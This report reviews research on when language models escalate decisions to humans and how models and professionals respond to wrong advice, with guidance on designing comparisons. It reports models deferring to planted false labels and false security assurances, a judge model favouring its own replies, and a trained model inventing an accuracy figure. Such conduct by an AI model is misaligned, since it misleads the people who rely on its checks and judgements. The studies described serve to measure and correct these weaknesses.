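*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) measured how readily each of eight language models escalated decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films somebody would prefer. For all four tasks, the researchers had records of what people actually did. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a human.

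The researchers varied the model's expected accuracy by adding a sentence about a simple statistical rule's record on similar cases. In one example, 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The researchers gave each model cases with many different percentages, and every model escalated less as the percentage rose.

The best point at which to stop escalating depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model's prediction is right, and R the cost of a wrong decision divided by the cost of asking a human. If asking costs 1, acting costs R × (1 − p) on average, so the model should escalate when

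R × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/R

If a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. A doctor who orders a blood test when the chance of sepsis is 10% is acting as if missing a case were at least ten times as bad as ordering a test.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's actual threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio at which that threshold would be right, found by solving the formula for the ratio.

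| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of a wrong decision, relative to asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

On the fitted line, a model with a threshold over 100% would escalate more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. The researchers had not told the models what a mistake would cost, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a hospital that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from a model that escalates most uncertain cases to one that acts on nearly all of them, and comparing their accuracy would not reveal the change. Size and manufacturer did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the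 smaller one, while the larger of the two GPT-5 models escalated less readily.

Two of these models also appear in the medical studies, where they showed similar tendencies. Llama 3.3 70B, which escalated the most readily here, recommended the most needless visits in the comparison with physicians. Qwen3.5-9B, which had one of the lowest thresholds here, missed a third of the escalations in the healthcare episodes. Two models are too few to prove that a model's tendency carries over from loan decisions to medical ones, especially as escalating meant recommending a clinic visit in one study and referring the case to a human colleague in another.

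### What the models believed about their accuracy

A model can also escalate badly because it misjudges its own chance of being right. To estimate this belief, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence about past accuracy and measured how often the model escalated. If a model escalated 30% of the time both without the sentence and with a stated accuracy of 85%, they inferred that it believed it was 85% accurate. This inference fails if removing the sentence changes anything else about how the model decides.

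By this measure, the models' average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Two-thirds of the 304 combinations of model and type of case showed overconfidence. GPT-5-mini seems well calibrated on average, with a belief of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its belief was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

The models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely unrelated to how often they escalated. Mixtral 8x7B rated its own accuracy highest, yet it and Llama 3.3 70B escalated the most cases. The same might be true of the Greek teachers and the doctors shown unsafe doses, since a professional can be sure of a judgement and still want a colleague to check it. More accurate confidence estimates won't help correct a model that escalates cases it is confident about.

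### Stating the costs and training the model

The researchers next told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. The table shows how often each model then made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
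| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen until it could also reason at length. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so the smaller differences may be chance, but combining stated costs with longer reasoning produced a large improvement in both models.

Training worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the sentence, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of asking. The model then almost always made the right choice, including on film preferences, which it had not seen in training.

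However, the trained model relied on the sentence that gave it an accuracy figure. When the researchers left that sentence out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. At a cost ratio of four to one, where the threshold falls at the edge of that range, it made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply a rule to a number that somebody else supplies, and a nurse or chatbot assessing a patient with stomach pain has no such number.

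### When a model sees wrong advice

Language models increasingly read the output of other software before they decide, like a nurse with a risk score on the screen, and that output can mislead them too. In the ChatGPT Health test, for example, relatives who played down a patient's symptoms were in effect giving bad advice. In borderline cases, their remarks multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. OpenEvidence showed no such effect on the same prompts.

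*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) examines models that check other programs' work. GPT-4.1 had to sort business messages that people had already labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. For 219 messages, the researchers showed it a wrong label, presented as the result of an earlier check. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had sorted correctly without the label, it moved 17 (10%) to the wrong category it was shown.

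A second set of 222 messages shows why models need an unaided baseline as much as people do. An earlier program had mislabelled all of these messages. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer 81.5% of the time when it saw the mistaken label and 65.8% of the time when it didn't. The label therefore accounts for about 16 points, which is much less deference than the 81.5% alone would suggest.

The models' response to a wrong number was less like the human pattern. In another experiment, eight models scored texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after learning that the text was a revision and that an earlier version had scored below 4. The researchers had picked the earlier scores at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores as a result. On one text that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether the earlier score was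 1.0 or 3.9. If the fall was the same in both cases, the weight of advice is 0.16 for the first and 0.58 for the second:

(4.36 − 5.00) / (1.0 − 5.00) = 0.16

(4.36 − 5.00) / (3.9 − 5.00) = 0.58

The two weights differ so much because GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to the presence of a low score, or to the statement that the text was a revision, rather than to how low the score was.

Telling the model to disregard earlier scores removed the loss of accuracy on the business messages but did not reduce the shift on the one text the researchers used to test it.

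### False assurances and false alarms

In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao compared two kinds of wrong advice. They had eleven configurations of language models look for security flaws in short pieces of code, which came with notes from an analysis program. For some flawed pieces, the researchers replaced a true note with a false assurance that the code contained the missing safety check. For some repaired pieces, they added a false alarm that a check was missing. The models could have refuted either by reading the code.

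False assurances did more damage than false alarms, which never significantly reduced accuracy. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurance, and the largest fall in any model was 19 percentage points. The same DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67% of the repaired pieces of code with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. Assurances had little effect on models that treated almost every piece of code as suspect, and two of the first four configurations found about as many flaws whatever the notes claimed.

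False marks also seemed to mislead experienced radiologists less than missing marks did, although trainees followed the false marks too. The comparison is loose, because the radiologists' software left a cancer unmarked, while Liu and Gao's notes contained an explicit false claim.

These studies don't support ranking people against models on resistance to bad advice, because none gave both the same wrong advice about the same cases. The physicians and models in the September comparison saw no advice. In the other studies, GPT-4.1 gave up 10% of its right answers, the raters of teaching videos under 4%, and the Milan radiologists perhaps 39%. But the researchers picked GPT-4.1's wrong labels at random from the two available, so many were probably implausible, whereas the radiologists saw suggestions only one category away from the truth. The people had also already committed to an answer,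 while GPT-4.1 started afresh each time.

Liu and Gao also tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared on new code. Adding a separate checking step worked better. The model checked each note against the code on its own, then saw which notes had failed before it judged the whole piece. In a test on 300 new pairs of code samples, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

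## How to design and read a comparison on the same cases

Researchers could avoid many of the gaps in these studies by planning the comparison before they collect any decisions.

### Four sets of decisions

Suppose a hospital wants to know how a risk score changes nurses' decisions to call a doctor. It needs four sets of decisions, called arms: those of nurses with no score, nurses with a right score, nurses with a wrong score, and the software alone. All four arms should cover the same cases, called shared items. The harm from wrong advice is the gap between nurses with a wrong score and nurses with none, and the benefit of right advice is the gap between nurses with a right score and nurses with none. Without the unaided nurses, researchers can measure only the sum of the two gaps, as in the best-known mammography experiment. The software's own decisions show what would happen if nobody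 checked them.

Agreement with advice can overstate reliance on it, because people may make the same decision unaided. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a formula based on age and criminal record recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases and agreed with it in 75.5% of them. The judge also made the recommended decision in 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden, so seeing it accounts for only 5.6 points of the agreement.

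The comparison also needs unaided decisions on the cases where the advice was wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten hard visual puzzles each. For those with AI help, the AI was right on six of the ten. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation solved 16.2% of the puzzles. To tell whether the wrong advice harmed them, we would need the unaided group's score on the puzzles the AI got wrong, which could be well above or below its overall 24.6%. In a second experiment by the same team, with logic questions from a law-school admission test, the best-performing participants corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors. That experiment had no unaided group, so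 we can't tell how many of those questions they would have got right alone.

People and models should also work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. Response format alone can change the result, as it did when models triaged emergencies. A study of escalation needs participants who make that decision at work. The framework instead recommends a representative sample of adults, which suits a question about human ability in general.

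### Three ways to get independent judgement

The easiest way to compare decisions on the same cases is to ask each person for a decision, show them the advice and ask again. Researchers can then see which correct decisions people changed after seeing the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures reliance this way, counting how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was different.

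People may change their minds on a second look even without advice, and the intensive-care simulation had no group to check for this. Such a group would answer twice and see nothing new in between. A harder problem is that people who have just written down an answer may defend it. Deciding first largely protected Yan's student teachers against misleading advice. A design in which people decide before they see the advice may therefore understate the harm on a ward where the score is on the screen from the start.

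In Cohen and colleagues' third experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0% before any AI help, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation. Some of the 13-point gain after the AI's answer could have come from reconsidering the puzzle, but the third look brought no gain, so extra looks alone probably explain little of it.

A second way is to have the same people judge the same cases weeks apart, once with advice and once without. Nobody sees the advice just after committing to an answer, and differences in ability cancel out because each person is compared with themselves. But people may remember a striking case or improve in between. If everybody works without AI first, as in several of the radiology studies, any improvement from practice looks like a benefit of the AI. Having half of the people start with the AI balances the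 effect of practice but doesn't remove lasting effects of the AI itself. A radiologist who used the software's marks in June may search less carefully without them in July, or may remember where the marks were.

The third way is a separate group that never sees the advice. Its members have nothing to remember or defend, and they resemble staff in a hospital without the software. The drawback is that two groups of people differ by chance. If nurses' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of

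10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 points

before anyone has seen any advice. An effect of 5 points would be hard to tell from luck. A separate group is the best baseline when professionals are plentiful, but a team that can recruit only 38 intensive-care doctors may do better to use each doctor twice and add a check for second thoughts.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice. In 124 of them, researchers randomly assigned individuals to separate groups. In 65, each person worked both with and without the algorithm, in random order, and in 21, people answered each case first without it and then with it. (An AI tool first sorted the trials, and Wang corrected its description of the design 95 times.)

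### Assigning the wrong advice

Software tends to make its mistakes on hard cases, and people do worse on hard cases whatever the software recommends. To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of difficulty, researchers can write a right and a wrong recommendation for every case and randomly assign which one each person sees. Some participants then see a given case with right advice, others see it with wrong advice, and the unaided group sees it with none, so its difficulty affects all three sets of decisions equally. Choudhury and colleagues instead fixed the order of right and wrong advice, and they warn that their participants' lower trust in wrong recommendations may partly reflect the particular cases.

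Giving wrong advice on half of the cases produces the most data about errors, but rotating a smaller set of wrong advice across the cases keeps the error rate realistic. With 200 cases, researchers can make ten lists of the same cases, each with wrong advice on a different 20. Every nurse then sees software that is right 90% of the time, and every case has wrong advice on one list and right advice on the other nine. Fifty nurses, five to a list, would make 1,000 decisions after wrong advice.

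Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that software makes. Cohen and colleagues instead used genuine AI answers and chose the puzzles so that 60% of the answers were right. Genuine errors are enough to measure harm if an unaided group works through the same cases. But they don't allow a fair comparison of right and wrong advice, because the right and wrong answers are on different cases.

The error rate also affects how much people rely on the tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw an AI tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Their bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If a bid reflected only the expected chance of success, people expected the tool to succeed about 54%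 of the time after seeing it succeed 90% of the time, and about 42% after seeing it succeed 50% of the time. The participants also had to write the tool's instructions, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered the bids.

People may not adjust at all if they never learn that the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliably right chatbot 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the reliably wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, and the reliably right one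 did no better, at 38%.

Choudhury's participants got feedback after every case, but a nurse who accepts a mistaken low score may not find out until the next morning, if ever. Nurses on a ward therefore have far less opportunity to adjust.

The order of the cases matters too. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, asked people to rate their trust in a system after every five cases. Of 28 experienced participants who saw the system at its best first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the software was performing as well as expected. An experiment that opens with a run of correct advice, as the mammography and intensive-care experiments did, may therefore test people when they are unusually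 trusting. To address this, researchers can shuffle the order separately for each person and record where each error fell.

### People who have used the software for months

A nurse may treat the thousandth risk score differently from the first. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed looked for such changes, and they recommend estimating four effects. The table illustrates these effects with invented percentages of correct decisions.

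| Effect | People compared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seeing advice for the first time, against never having had it | 86% − 80% = +6 |
| Habituation | Having had advice all along, against seeing it for the first time | 83% − 86% = −3 |
| Global | Having had advice all along, against never having had it | 83% − 80% = +3 |
| Skilling | Having just lost the advice, against never having had it | 77% − 80% = −3 |

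The global effect is the immediate effect plus habituation. A trial that reported only the 3-point gain would not show that the gain had halved since the software arrived, or that staff now did worse than before whenever the software was down.

To measure all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people have the advice throughout, some never have it, some start without it and get it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times.

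In 52 of the trials they reviewed, researchers instead decided at random, decision by decision or in blocks, whether a person saw the advice. This seems fair, since every person makes both kinds of decision, but it gives a biased answer if people adapt. Suppose that the software is right 90% of the time and that people who always have it end up agreeing with it 20 points more often than they did at first. If they see it on only half of their cases, then in Wang and Baiocchi's model they acquire only half of the habit, or 10 points. When someone who would have disagreed with the software agrees instead, the decision improves nine times out of ten and gets worse once. The trial therefore understates the benefit of always having the software by

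(20 − 10) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 8 percentage points

When the advice is wrong, staff who are used to the AI would follow it 10 percentage points more often than the same trial shows, so a hospital relying on the trial would expect too few errors.

In simulations with a habit as strong as this one, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment only with about 175 decision-makers or more. With a habit half as strong, it needed about 833. The median trial in the review had 89. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that small trials consider assigning each person to have the advice throughout or not at all, although this design cannot estimate the other three effects.

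### Matching the answers case by case

Suppose that 40 cases in a study need escalation, and professionals escalate 32 of them while a model escalates 24. The gap could be chance, depending on which cases each escalated, because only the cases on which they differed help show who is better. If the professionals escalated all 24 of the model's cases and eight more, those cases split 8 to 0 in the professionals' favor. If both escalated only 20 of the same cases, the split is 12 to 4.

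McNemar's test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is 0.8% for a split of 8 to 0 and 7.7% for 12 to 4. Readers who see only the totals can't tell which of these applies. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that AI benchmarks should publish every response to every item, and describes a collection of more than 10.7 million such responses. Publishing individual responses is at least as necessary for comparisons of people with models.

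Most studies have many people judging each case, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Suppose 20 doctors each judge 50 cases, which makes 1,000 answers. If the answers from any one doctor are only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information about doctors in general as

1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 169

answers from 169 different doctors. Answers about the same case are also alike, so a few unusually misleading scans can create an effect that disappears with other scans.

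A mixed-effects model accounts for differences between people and between cases by giving each person and each case its own starting level. In Choudhury's analysis of trust, the measured factors, such as whether the advice was right, explained 18% of the variation in ratings, and the starting levels of the 68 participants and 42 cases explained another 32%. An analysis that ignored these starting levels would have treated a habitually trusting nurse's 21 ratings as 21 separate pieces of evidence.

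The same study shows how to compare two effects. Its participants saw one of two fixed sequences of cases. Trust fell by 0.056 of a point per case in one and stayed level in the other. Choudhury and colleagues put both trends into one model and estimated the difference, 0.064 of a point per case (95% interval 0.027 to 0.102), instead of only reporting that one trend was significant and the other was not. The trends differed, but the sequences also had different cases and only one had a time limit, so the order of errors may not be the reason. Radiology researchers could test in the same way whether wrong advice shifts the next step more than the rating, by recording both for every reader and case and estimating the difference between the two shifts.

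### Who decides which answer is right

All of these calculations depend on the reference answer, which can vary with the person who sets it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and had four AI models reply. A good reply would recognise that something was missing and either ask about it or avoid a confident answer. The four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, judged 50 of them without knowing which model had written each.

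The model judges approved between 66% and 84% of those 50 replies. One clinician approved 52% and the other 70%. A developer could therefore report that 84% or 52% of the same replies were safe, depending on which judge they used.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 37 of the 50, or 74%. Two people with their approval rates would agree about 51% of the time by chance. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

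(0.74 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.47

where 1 would be perfect agreement. If two clinicians match on 74% of items, a model that matches one of them 74% of the time is doing as well as the other clinician. GPT-5.5 matched the more lenient clinician on 39 items, two more than the stricter clinician did. But 9 of its 11 disagreements with that clinician were approvals of replies that the clinician had rejected, and so were 17 of its 18 disagreements with the stricter one. For a question about safety, errors that nearly all go in the same direction matter more than the overall rate of agreement.

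GPT-5.5 also approved 86% of its own replies, 16 points more than the other three judges approved on average. It approved the other models' replies about 5 points more often than those judges did, so roughly 11 of the 16 points look like favouritism. With 50 conversations, those 11 points could be due to chance.

Some of the disagreement comes from poor test items. Afrasyab checked the 33 different prompts behind the 50 replies and judged that 14 were still answerable after the cut and 7 did not call for a clinical decision.

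In a study of escalation, at least two clinicians who do the job should decide whether each case needs escalating, without first seeing any advice or any model's answer. The researchers should report how often the clinicians agreed and show the results against each clinician's decisions separately. Dropping the cases they disagreed on would make everybody look better and remove the cases where a senior opinion is most useful.

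Later outcomes can't show whether every escalation was needed, because a doctor's visit can change them and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and they show that random assignment solves part of it. Suppose a computer randomly decides whether the nurse sees the advice for each patient. The share of patients who would have been fine without a call should then be the same with and without advice. The nurse either rightly leaves each of these patients alone or calls a doctor unnecessarily. If nurses rightly leave alone 70 of every 100 patients without advice and 66 with it, the advice must have added 4 unnecessary escalations per 100 patients. This comparison shows how many unnecessary escalations the advice added, but not the total.

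### A worked example

The table covers an invented study of 200 cases, 40 of which needed escalation. It shows how professionals alone, a model alone, and professionals who saw the model's advice handled them. In the last column, a missed escalation counts as 10 and an unnecessary one as 1.

| | Escalated, of 40 who needed it | Escalated, of 160 who did not | Correct | Missed | Unnecessary | Total cost |
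|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 32 | 32 | 80% | 8 | 32 | 112 |
| Model alone | 24 | 8 | 88% | 16 | 8 | 168 |
| Professionals with advice | 28 | 16 | 86% | 12 | 16 | 136 |

The model has the highest accuracy and the highest cost. It makes 24 errors and the professionals make 40, but it misses 16 escalations and they miss 8.

The ranking depends on how much worse a missed escalation is than an unnecessary one. Call that ratio r. The professionals' errors then cost 8r + 32 and the model's cost 16r + 8. The two are equal when

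8r + 32 = 16r + 8

24 = 8r

r = 3

The model alone does better than unaided professionals only if r, the harm of a missed escalation relative to an unnecessary one, is below 3. Professionals with advice have a weighted error total of 12r + 16, which equals the model's total at r = 2 and the unaided professionals' total at r = 4. So the model alone has the lowest total when r is below 2, professionals with advice when r is between 2 and 4, and professionals alone when r is above 4. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad (r = 1). Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend reporting the range of r over which the data favour each system, and the range where the data are inconclusive.

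A hospital might be able to keep the model and change its threshold. The model's d′, which measures how well it tells cases apart, is 1.90, slightly better than the professionals' 1.68. It does worse because it escalates less readily, with a criterion c of 0.70 against their 0. If the software gives a risk figure and the hospital lowers the threshold until c is 0, the model would miss about 7 cases and escalate about 27 unnecessarily. If each miss counts as much as 10 unnecessary escalations, the weighted total of errors would be about 96, compared with 112 for the professionals.

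The last row of the table combines the effects of right and wrong advice. Suppose the professionals and the model had 20 correct escalations in common, as in the 12-to-4 split above.

| Cases that needed escalation | Professionals alone | Professionals with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 24 that the model escalated | 20 | 23 |
| 16 that the model missed | 12 | 5 |
| All 40 | 32 | 28 |

The advice led the professionals to escalate three more of the cases the model caught and seven fewer of the cases it missed. A study that reported only the fall in the total from 32 to 28 would hide the drop in the rate of correct escalation, from 75% to 31%, on the cases the model missed.

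### Questions to ask about a published comparison

If nobody judged the same cases without the AI advice, a study can show how people performed with the advice but not how the advice affected their performance. If somebody did, the next thing to look for is whether the study reports those unaided results separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

Percentages need a stated denominator. The 12 missed escalations in the worked example are 30% of the cases that needed escalating, 6% of all cases and 8% of the cases that nobody escalated. The 16 unnecessary escalations are 10% of the patients who didn't need one but 36% of all escalations. A reader who wants to know what share of sick patients the staff overlooked needs the 30%, and a manager planning the on-call doctor's workload needs the 36%.

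It also matters whether participants actually escalated anything. Some researchers ask them to call a doctor, order a test or choose a next step. Others collect a rating and count everything above a cutoff as an escalation, whether or not the person would have acted on it. In the brain-scan study, the harm from false marks appeared only in the follow-up recommendations.

Studies usually include far more true cases than a workplace sees, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose that only 20 patients in 1,000 need escalation, and that the professionals and the model in the worked example keep the same error rates. The professionals would miss 4 and escalate 196 unnecessarily, while the model would miss 8 and escalate 49 unnecessarily. The costs are equal when

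4r + 196 = 8r + 49

which gives r ≈ 37. The model is now the cheaper choice unless a missed escalation is more than 37 times as bad as an unnecessary one, where previously the dividing line was 3. People may also behave differently when true cases are rare, so the error rates themselves may not carry over.

Finally, did the participants have the information and help they would have at work? *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a report on experiments in which physicians learned from evidence that contradicted an AI, acknowledges that clinicians normally know the patient's history and other illnesses and have more than two options. Its participants also didn't know whether the AI had been tested, and may have assumed that it had. Extra information can protect professionals from wrong advice, as it seems to have done at the child-abuse hotline. Most experiments also leave out the senior colleague, and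 even in the intensive-care simulation, where doctors could ask for help, nobody answered. A participant who would have phoned someone has to guess, which may make the advice look more harmful than it would be on a well-staffed ward.
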